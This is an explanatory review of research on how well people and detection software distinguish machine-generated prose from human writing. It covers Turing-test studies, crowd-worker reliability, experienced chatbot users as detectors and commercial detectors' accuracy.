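# Human judgement of machine-made writing and music, and why generated prose reads as generic

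## How machine text is made and what judges are asked

Since computer programs began to produce readable prose, researchers have asked people to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, to pick the better of two passages, or to give a passage a score. Similar tests exist for music. Untrained readers often fail to identify the machine's work. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), a study of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, they were right 49.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. In some later experiments, readers liked the machine's version better than the human one. Yet machine prose has a reputation for blandness, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on how much the outputs of language models vary, describes its recognisable manner as smooth on the surface and repetitive underneath.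 These findings seem to conflict in large part because they are treated as findings about one thing, but a text can be hard to identify as machine-written without being good, and people can like a text that they would also call predictable.

The guessing test is the oldest. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right answer after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, although many people remember the 70% as a pass mark.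 Literature and music were part of the dispute from the start. The first sample question in Turing's paper asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and Turing was partly answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of emotions it had felt. Researchers who built text generators later adapted the idea to score their systems, and *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, calls human evaluation a surrogate of the Turing test. Researchers trusted automatic scores that tracked human ones, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) explains, so human ratings became the "gold standard". In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase is still in use, although a shrinking share of papers on long generated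 texts use human judges.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a simplified example with only three possible tokens instead of many thousands, "The house at the end of the lane was" might be followed by "empty" with a probability of 50%, "quiet" with 30% and "yellow" with 20%. Because the draw is random, running the model again from the same opening can lead to a different story.

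Whoever runs the model can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes the rule. Each probability is raised to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and the model draws a word in proportion to the results. At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.5 "empty" rises to about 66% and "yellow" falls to just over 10%, while at t = 2 "yellow" rises to 26%. When t is close to zero, the model almost always picks "empty".

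The probabilities come from training. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a first phase, called pre-training, in which the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, and learns to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since many documents that contain a question are exam papers.

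Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI describes it as the step that brings human choice into the model and makes it safer and more usable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, covers the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers; preference training, which rewards outputs resembling those that raters (people, or other models standing in for them) preferred; and further reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on a test, such as a program that checks a mathematical result. The order varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their finished versions. Of these, OLMo 2 went through preference training before its final round of reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning first. One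 variant of OLMo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning.

Temperature is applied as the model generates text, and only sharpens or flattens probabilities the model already has. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. So "a machine wrote it" can describe text from quite different kinds of model. The readers in the 2021 study read text from GPT-3 as a base model, which the researchers had prompted with three human texts of the kind they wanted. Nearly everything people now read from a chatbot comes from a post-trained model.

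The instructions given to a model also affect whether judges take it for a person, so a test result applies to the model and prompt together. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game with an interrogator who chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When the instructions for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of that year, described a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games. When the instructions mostly just asked it to pass for human, they did so in 36%.

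### Four questions about one passage

Suppose a model has produced this:

> The moon is a patient lamp. Each night it gathers its own soft light and lays it across the harbour, as if to promise the sleeping boats that morning will come.

And suppose a deckhand has written this in a diary:

> Moon up. Could see Dougie's boat, tied badly again.

In a detection test, a researcher shows a reader the moon passage and asks who made it. The reader wrongly says a person did, because it sounds tender. In a blind preference test, the researcher shows her both passages without naming their sources and asks which one she prefers. She chooses the machine's lamp over Dougie's boat. The researcher can also ask for a quality rating, and the same reader may give the lamp seven out of seven for fluency and two for originality. The passage fails on correctness, however well it reads, because the moon has no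 light of its own and only reflects the sun's.

Those answers are consistent with one another. The reader could also have guessed "machine" and preferred the passage anyway. Each answer depends on how the researcher set up the question. A preference depends on what the text is compared with, so the same passage may lose to a good poem. A rating depends on the scale and on how carefully the judge reads. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* warns that fluency is the easiest quality to assess, particularly for people who are paid in a way that rewards speed. The errors of newer models tend to be in the content, where a quick reading misses them. For example, a judge who rushes through the moon passage will notice its rhythm but miss the error in its astronomy.

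Researchers use all of these questions and do not always explain their choice. Mei and colleagues manually reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. About 26% asked for a yes-or-no judgement, 22% for a comparison of two texts, 22% for a rating on a Likert scale (a short set of graded answers, such as "disagree" to "agree") and 21% for a number. Nearly all named the quality they meant to measure, but only around half described the guidelines they gave the judges. If a study doesn't describe its guidelines, its scores for a quality such as "coherence" are hard to compare with those from other studies.

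### One text and a thousand

The moon passage is also generic, meaning that it uses the most expected words and images for its subject, such as soft light, a harbour and sleeping boats. A reader who has read enough descriptions of the moon can notice this in a single text.

Homogeneity, unlike genericness, is a property of a set of texts. If a model is asked for a paragraph about the moon a thousand times and 600 of the answers contain a lamp, the set is homogeneous, but a reader who saw only one answer couldn't tell. Generic prose and homogeneity often occur together, but not always. A program that returned the same strange and excellent sentence every time would be completely homogeneous without being generic. Dhingra also distinguishes sameness across repeated requests to one model from sameness between models that different developers trained independently.

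Hashimoto and colleagues use a simple example to show that judging one text at a time can miss a machine's lack of variety. In their example, human sentences are spread evenly over a large set, and the machine can produce only one sentence from that set. A judge who sees one text at a time, and does not know what else the machine produces, has no basis for calling that sentence machine-made. Her error rate is 50%, the same as it would be against a machine that reproduces the whole range of human sentences.

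Their experiments show this effect. They built a score from human ratings on which 1 means that the ratings cannot separate machine text from human text. For a model that wrote news headlines, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised this score from 0.58 to 0.92. A companion score for diversity, which also used the model's own probabilities, fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Anyone who looked only at the human ratings would have reported a large improvement and missed the loss of diversity. The model dates from 2018 and wrote only single sentences, and the crowd workers rated how *typical* each sentence was, so the question favoured predictable sentences.

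Showing judges a whole set of responses helps them assess its variety only a little. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, crowd workers had trouble rating the variety of more than ten responses at once. They also marked down varied sets of poor quality unless the researchers told them to ignore quality. Sameness across thousands of stories is better measured by counting what recurs.

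### Reading the numbers

A detector, whether a person or a program, can miss machine texts and can also wrongly flag human ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. Suppose a reader judges 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. She flags 80 of the machine texts, a **true positive rate** of 80%, and 10 of the human texts, a **false positive rate** of 10%. If she then judges 1,000 competition entries, 50 of them machine-made, at the same rates she will catch 40 machine entries and wrongly flag 95 human ones, so most of the entries she flags will be human-written.

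**Chance level** is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely answers and 25% with four. Small samples often land above or below it by luck. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 people chat with a friend or colleague and, at the same time, with a program imitating that person; 13 of the 20 picked the real one. Twenty fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time, so the result does not show that people could tell the difference. Guessing would very rarely produce the same 65% among 200 people, a split of 130 to 70.

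Even in a large study, a score at chance may only mean that the judges were not paying attention. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games, so they were evidently paying attention. Against GPT-4.5 in its slangy role, they identified the real person just 27% of the time. This is far below chance, so they were responding to some difference between the two and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

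Studies that compare two texts usually report a **win probability** or **odds**. Among the participants whom Jones and Bergen recruited online, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 games and lost 36. The win probability is 111 out of 147, or about 76%, and the odds are 111 to 36, or about 3.1 wins for each loss. Even odds are 1, which is a win probability of 50%. Many papers also report an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another and is easy to misread. Among undergraduates the same model won 74 games and lost 33, odds of about 2.2, so the odds ratio between the groups is about 1.4, though the win probability rises only from 69% to 76%. An odds ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75% and a probability of 10% to 25%, so it does not mean "three times as likely".

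The last measure concerns the judges themselves. Two raters who sort texts into "good" and "bad" will agree on some of them by accident, and **kappa** corrects for that. It takes the agreement beyond what accident would produce and divides it by the most there could have been. If each rater calls half the texts good, they agree by accident 50% of the time; should they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6. Now let each call 90% of the texts good. Accidental agreement rises to 82%, and an impressive-looking 85% yields a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than accident. (Krippendorff's alpha, which several studies report instead, makes the same kind of correction and can handle more than two raters.)

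When Mei and colleagues had coders answer yes-or-no questions about what a paper had reported, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The coders were trained and the questions were fairly factual, so judgements of prose can be expected to show less agreement. A low kappa may result from vague instructions or from differences in readers' tastes, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. The papers they reviewed most often used three judges, and about half of the papers with more than one judge reported no measure of agreement.

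## Crowd workers judging GPT-3 text

Elizabeth Clark and colleagues recruited the judges for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Researchers who built text generators often collected human ratings there, and Clark's team wanted to know what they could still learn from such ratings now that models wrote fluently. The judges lived in the United States, had good records on the site and earned $1.25 for reading five passages. They rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Those who chose "definitely human-written" explained why, and the others said what they would change to make the text seem more human.

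The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, all cut off at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. For each kind, the researchers collected 50 human texts and generated 50 with GPT-3 and 50 with GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. The human stories were amateur work from the discussion site Reddit, not filtered for quality, and all began "Once upon a time", the same words the models received as a prompt. For news, the models received the headline and first sentence of a real article, and for recipes, a title and a list of ingredients. The researchers set the temperature to 0.7.

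Each judge read one kind of text, with human passages mixed in among those of a single model. There were 130 judges for each of the six combinations, or 780 in all. Those who read GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and those who read GPT-3 were right 49.9% of the time. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%, a Cohen's d of 0.57. (Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

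The GPT-3 judges answered "human" nearly two-thirds of the time. They flagged about 36% of GPT-3's texts as machine-made and, as the published figures imply, about 35% of the human ones. About half of their answers were "definitely" one or the other. The share was almost the same among the GPT-2 judges, so the GPT-3 judges were about as sure of themselves even though they were in effect guessing.

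### The judges' reasons

Clark's team sorted the reasons judges gave in 150 comments on GPT-3 and human texts. Of these reasons, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, style and tone, and only 25% concerned content, such as whether the text repeated itself, made sense or got its facts right. The rest were beliefs about what machines can and cannot do. Judging by form worked poorly because GPT-3 writes fluently. In a small pilot study that included graduate students in language technology, the most accurate judges focused on repetition and seldom mentioned style.

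The judges also gave contradictory reasons. Some cited grammatical errors, formality and clarity as signs of a human author, while others cited the same features as signs of a machine. One judge concluded that a person had written a text because its punctuation was correct ("no bot could write this"), and another because it lacked an Oxford comma ("a computer would know better"). Judges of GPT-3 text agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.00 and 0.05.

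Many judges underestimated the model. GPT-3 had written a story about a noble pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and one judge thought a machine could not understand such a wish. Another called a text human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about". A language model can write about love without having experienced it because its training texts contain so much writing on the subject.

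### Three kinds of brief training

The researchers then repeated the GPT-3 experiment with 1,170 new judges, who received one of three kinds of training:

- **Instructions** recommended looking for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Accuracy was 52%.
- **Examples** consisted of three practice passages. After each guess, the judge saw the right answer and a short explanation. Accuracy was 55%.
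- **Comparison** used the same practice passages, but paired each with a passage of the opposite origin that began from the same prompt. Accuracy was 53%.

Only training with examples, which raised accuracy by five points to 55%, was significantly better than no training, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The examples also shifted people's attention to content, which doubled to 50% of the reasons they gave. People became more confident too, with "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to about 65%, a much larger increase than the gain in accuracy.

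Researchers still cite the 55% figure as evidence about training in general. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, cites it to support the claim that training does not close the gap. But the training consisted of at most three practice rounds, in a task that paid no more than $2.25, so the figure is weak evidence about what longer practice could achieve.

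### English teachers and crowd workers

Mechanical Turk itself may have been part of the problem. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, looked at 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used it to judge stories, puns and similar texts. Of these, 32 did not report the workers' required qualifications and 35 did not report their pay.

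The team then ran its own test, in which people rated the quality of stories instead of guessing their origin. Crowd workers and three English teachers scored stories of up to 150 words on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, using a scale of 1 to 5. The set included 200 human stories from Reddit and 200 by a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained further on such stories. Three people rated each story, and the researchers did not tell the teachers that some were machine-written.

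| Judges and set-up | Coherence: human stories | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human stories | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task on three days with different workers. The same human stories averaged 3.37 for likability on the first day and 3.73 on the second. GPT-2's stories scored 3.42, so whether they appeared more likable than the human stories depended on which day's human ratings were used.

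Many workers barely read the stories. Amazon's timer overstated their working time because they opened several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker's official average was six minutes per story, but the true average was 22 seconds. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds to read a story and score it on four scales. When the researchers removed those workers from the second day's data, the coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Under stricter entry requirements of 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, fast workers still gave 35% of the ratings.

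Workers judged the stories much better when they saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side, rating GPT-2's clearly lower on coherence, relevance and likability. Both they and the teachers gave the two kinds almost the same score for grammar, since GPT-2 already wrote grammatical English. A worker who sees only incoherent stories may start to grade them generously, and seeing a human story on the same screen corrects this.

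The teachers found the difference without a side-by-side view, which suggests that expertise matters. But they had also rated all 200 human stories a week before they saw GPT-2's. They told the researchers that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most of the workers rated only one or two, so practice may explain part of the teachers' success. Three more teachers, hired through a freelancing site, produced the same pattern. Teachers cost more than crowd workers, but not prohibitively so, at $187.50 or $262.50 for 200 stories compared with $144. These results concern GPT-2, whose text Clark's untrained judges could also detect to some extent. They do not show that teachers would have noticed anything wrong with GPT-3's text.

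### Ability, incentives or the task

Carelessness was probably not the main cause of the poor results, because paying people for right answers did little to help. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, some of them generated by language models of that time. In the main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was 51.6% with a bonus for right answers and 51.2% with immediate feedback.

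The researchers then asked 1,300 other crowd workers whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. Two or three workers read each profile. A rule that labelled a profile machine-made if at least a third of its readers had marked it as either was right 58.8% of the time. The profiles therefore contained usable clues that ordinary readers noticed. People who had to name the source combined these clues with misleading ones, such as taking long words as a sign of a machine when they were more common in the human profiles. When Jakesch and colleagues selected machine profiles that fitted people's idea of human writing, participants called them human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written.

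Feedback worked better in a later experiment. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants who learned the right answer after each of 17 pairs averaged 65.1% correct, and those who learned their results only at the end averaged 55.4%. Participants without feedback did worst on the answers they were most confident in, getting fewer than half of them right. The experiment differed from the one with profiles in language, model and use of pairs, so it is hard to say which difference made feedback useful. Generated text may be easier to detect in Czech, since language models are trained on less Czech than English.

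Incentives and instruction together also seem to help. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students read a passage one sentence at a time and stopped where they thought a machine had taken over from the human author. Most of the machine text came from GPT-2 XL. The students picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and some were consistently much better than others. One class improved with practice. Its students earned course credit in proportion to their scores and received a detailed guide to the errors that models make. Another class, which received the same credit regardless of score and only basic instructions, did not improve. Because the first class had both advantages, it is unclear which of them mattered.

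On this evidence, the score of 49.9% reflects the conditions of the test rather than a limit on human ability. People with mistaken ideas about machines read five short passages, with nothing to compare them with and no way to find out that they were wrong. Money alone does little to correct mistaken ideas, but experience may do more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research showing that people who use chatbots every day for writing can identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

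### From "no significant difference" to "indistinguishable"

A study that finds no significant difference from chance does not show that people cannot tell machine text from human text. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if everyone were guessing, and a small study will often give unsurprising results even when the judges have some skill. The 13 right answers out of 20 in the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, are compatible with any underlying success rate from about 43% to 82%.

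To support the claim that people cannot tell GPT-3 text from human text, a study has to be precise enough to confine their accuracy to a narrow band around 50%. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* comes close. It has 1,950 answers from the untrained judges of GPT-3, and its test statistics imply an uncertainty of a little over two percentage points either way, so the average accuracy of such judges on those passages was probably between 48% and 52%. This is good evidence about the average but weak evidence about individuals, because each judge saw only five passages. About 12 of the 390 judges would have got all five right by luck, so a few real experts among them would have been impossible to pick out.

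Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) drew a broader conclusion from weaker evidence in *Can Humans Tell?*, a study of news. They collected 2,318 judgements on a website where people used sliders to show whether a news fragment seemed human or machine-made, and real or fake. The machine fragments came from six models, none newer than GPT-4o. The average slider positions for human and machine text hardly differed (d = 0.04, p = 0.38), and the researchers concluded that the two are indistinguishable. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, and d would be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The study could therefore easily have missed a difference conventionally called small.

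The published numbers also conflict. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, but it also reports 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a later report from the same website, gives 504 participants and 2,438 judgements, and says that people recognised 58.4% of the machine texts. This isn't clear evidence of skill, because the researchers counted a slider left exactly in the middle as an answer of "machine". The later report also found that answers which took more than 34 seconds were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster ones. That fits the concern about hurried reading on Mechanical Turk, but slower readers may simply have answered "machine" more often, which raises the score when almost every text is machine-made.

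*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review, gathered 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to identify machine-made text, images or voices. In 17 of them the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six they reported that people did. Ramos thought the studies too different to combine into one figure, but concluded that people are generally unreliable at detecting such material. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. One of these came from 576 Hungarian readers of narratives, who were right 66% of the time.

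That count depends on how the review calculates uncertainty. It treats each judge as a single observation, however many texts that judge has read. In one of the studies, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because the review counts them as a sample of two, the plausible range is roughly 33% to 100%, and their result does not register as better than chance. This is a reasonable precaution against generalising from two people to everyone, but such a wide range is not evidence that they were guessing. At least eight of the text studies had fewer than 20 judges. The review does support the more modest conclusion that an untested reader's opinion about who wrote a text deserves little trust.

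Even if a precise measurement put a group of readers at 50%, the texts could still differ in ways those readers miss. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same essay question to 240 people and to four ChatGPT models, which wrote 30 essays each. They used a program to measure vocabulary in six ways, such as how soon a word recurs and how evenly a writer spreads the words used. The human and machine essays differed significantly on all six measures, and the machine essays had the more varied vocabulary. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers. Detection software can use differences of this kind. In *TURING* (2026), two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy, well above the people who judged the same kind of text and barely improved with practice.

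## Frequent chatbot users as detectors

A group can average near 50% even when some of its members are very good at the task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for such people among freelancers and found five whose majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles.

The articles were English non-fiction, averaging a little over 700 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *National Geographic*. The researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length of each human article and had it write its own version, so both halves covered the same subjects. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In two batches the researchers also tried to disguise the machine-written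 articles. The readers saw the articles in random order, without titles.

For each article, readers chose "human" or "machine", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced their choice and wrote a paragraph explaining it. They earned $2 per article. The written explanation was partly a check on attention, which Karpinska's earlier work had found lacking among Mechanical Turk workers.

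Five people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. Four of them either did not use chatbots or did not use them for writing. These four labelled 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, so they could barely tell the two apart, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, classified 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

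Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background. Together the five flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 3% to 4% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4.39, not much higher than that of the people who were guessing. They had no training for the task, and nobody told them which of their answers were right. By majority vote, they caught 149 of the 150 machine articles across all five batches and flagged none of the 150 human ones.

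### What each group looked for

The inexperienced readers treated fancy or unusual words as signs of a machine. Jakesch and colleagues had found that readers did much the same with long words in personal profiles. But an unusual word is evidence of a machine only if machines use it more often than people do in the same kind of text. GPT-4o used some fairly ordinary words far too often, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", and a reader has to see a lot of chatbot prose to recognize them as signs of a machine. One experienced reader took "chunky" and "musky", in an article about food, as signs of a person.

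The inexperienced readers took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. This led to many false accusations, because news agency journalists write neutrally on purpose. The readers also expected people to write more grammatically than a machine, but the machine's grammar was close to perfect, while the professional writers left small errors and irregularities.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the experienced readers' 1,500 explanations into categories to see which clues they relied on. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The readers noticed sentences built on "not only … but also", examples that always came in threes, and cheerful endings that summed up the article. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while the models varied it with "notes" and "explains", and that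 everyone quoted in a machine article sounded like the article itself. That last clue was partly a result of the prompt, which had asked the models to include quotations from experts.

None of the five readers noticed everything. Only one picked up on the names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. Another mostly considered whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how specific the details were. This variety is probably why the panel's vote did so much better than most of the individual readers. The panel missed only one article, written by o1-pro. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure misjudged it.

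Vocabulary also often misled readers. They cited it in 31% of their explanations when they wrongly flagged a human article as machine-written, usually because the journalist had used "crucial" or "delve".

### Five selected people and the models of 2024

The study's title overstates what its recruitment supports. Ten candidates, all frequent chatbot users who had edited generated text, took a short test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five candidates passed with at least four correct answers, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full batch. Guessing would have got about two of the ten through the short test, so as a group they had some skill, but six of the ten did not qualify despite having the right background.

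The selection also inflates the 92.7% figure, because the researchers chose people by their scores on the same batch that produced it. In the four later batches, which are a better test, the five readers flagged an average of 85.5% of the machine articles and 6% of the human ones.

Most of that drop comes from one person, who caught 93% to 100% of the machine articles in the second and third batches but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another reader, who had never used Claude, flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch as machine-written. Neither reader's errors show in the majority vote, but a teacher who asked just one such reader about a student's essay would not have that protection.

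The articles were also professional, edited American journalism. In a pilot, the original five readers judged stories from Reddit, and the four inexperienced ones caught 62.5% of the machine-written ones, partly by noticing superficial differences such as the Reddit writers' use of capitals and abbreviations. Only one experienced reader judged fiction in this study, and that fiction was informal.

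Other research supports the idea that experience helps. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 researchers and students who worked with language models judge almost 9,000 examples in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%. In most of the tests, they saw a human text and a machine text on the same subject and had to say which was which, an easier task than judging one text alone. Many of the results come from a single reader. Accuracy fell to about 50% for short Arabic tweets and for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to the amount of Wikipedia in the models' training data. The readers' most general clue was that people gave exact figures, names, places and dates where the models stayed vague.

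Using AI often does not seem to be enough. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, how often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy, with or without feedback. One of the four inexperienced readers in the American study also used chatbots every day, for work in finance and operations. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. In one study Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written passages of German academic prose and 64% of the human ones. Reading and correcting a lot of machine prose may be what matters, but with five people it is hard to separate this from a natural eye for style.

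Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey answers written with the help of chatbots. Two raters, working separately, largely agreed on which answers looked machine-written, with an alpha of 0.72, compared with at most 0.05 among the crowd workers who read GPT-3. But the researchers didn't know who or what had actually written the answers, so they could compare the raters' judgements only with their own set of warning signs. The raters accepted 11 participants flagged by those signs and suspected six who were not flagged.

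The word "delve" and the name Emily were clues to the models of 2024, but the clues have changed. In *Frontier models need only one text*, a study of detection by software, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had current models explain how they recognised each company's prose. According to these explanations, OpenAI's models often use aphorisms and careful hedging, Anthropic's use dry wit and quiet endings, and Google's use many adjectives and stock phrases.

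### Software on the same articles

Most programs that detect machine text work in one of two ways. Some, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since machine text tends to contain words that a model rates as likely. Others, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on large collections of labelled examples to tell human and machine text apart. Russell and colleagues ran both kinds on their 300 articles and also asked GPT-4o whether a person or a machine had written each one.

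The table gives the percentage of machine articles that each judge caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged. The last column averages all five batches, including the disguised ones.

| Judge | GPT-4o articles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles | o1-pro articles | All five batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 99 (0) |
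| Average single reader | 93 (3) | 94 (10) | 79 (3) | 87 (6) |
| Pangram | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 98 (2) |
| GPTZero | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 77 (0) | 84 (1) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 (0) | 97 (3) | 87 (0) | 73 (2) |
| Binoculars | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 73 (0) | 67 (1) |
| GPT-4o, simply asked | 100 (10) | 93 (10) | 57 (3) | 71 (7) |

(For GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, the paper prints overall detection rates somewhat higher than its own batch figures imply.)

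Only Pangram performed nearly as well as the panel. All the detectors did well on GPT-4o articles, but their results differed on articles from the newer o1-pro. Each figure for a single batch is based on 30 machine and 30 human articles, so one article changes it by about three percentage points. The panel mislabelled none of the 150 human articles, which is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2%.

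Larger tests have since favoured Pangram. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that in the developer's own evaluation, Pangram 4 detected more than 99% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.004% of human ones. Developers' figures deserve some suspicion, but independent tests also favour Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks it first of seven detectors, with a score of 0.98 out of 1, ahead of GPTZero at 0.91. A third commercial product, Originality.ai, caught plenty of machine text but flagged too much human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 control-period web pages that the researchers treat as human-written. It did less well in languages other than English, catching 71% of the machine texts.

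Detectors whose code is public have a worse record. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 in its original paper, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46 in later studies by other groups. Creo and Ranganath also compared 16 detectors, including their own, on 5,000 texts. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, none caught more than 64% of the machine ones, and Binoculars caught 1.4%. An older statement that "AI detectors don't work" may therefore be right about the programs its author tried.

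By late 2026, general chatbots had caught up with the specialised detection software. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had written each text, shown one at a time, without web access or examples. On 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by machine. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Chatbots had improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The 12 authors include Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, as well as an employee of Pangram's developer, though the finding that cheaper chatbots match Pangram does little to promote it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376. At the 2025 study's pay rates, a panel of five people would cost about $14,000.

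These figures mostly concern texts with a single author, human or machine, but much real writing is mixed. When a model had only rewritten or polished a person's draft, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the model's involvement 81% of the time. Detectors often have a "mixed" label for such cases, which is much less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives from GPTZero and Pangram under the "AI" label. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones, GPTZero's false positive rate on whole essays rose tenfold.

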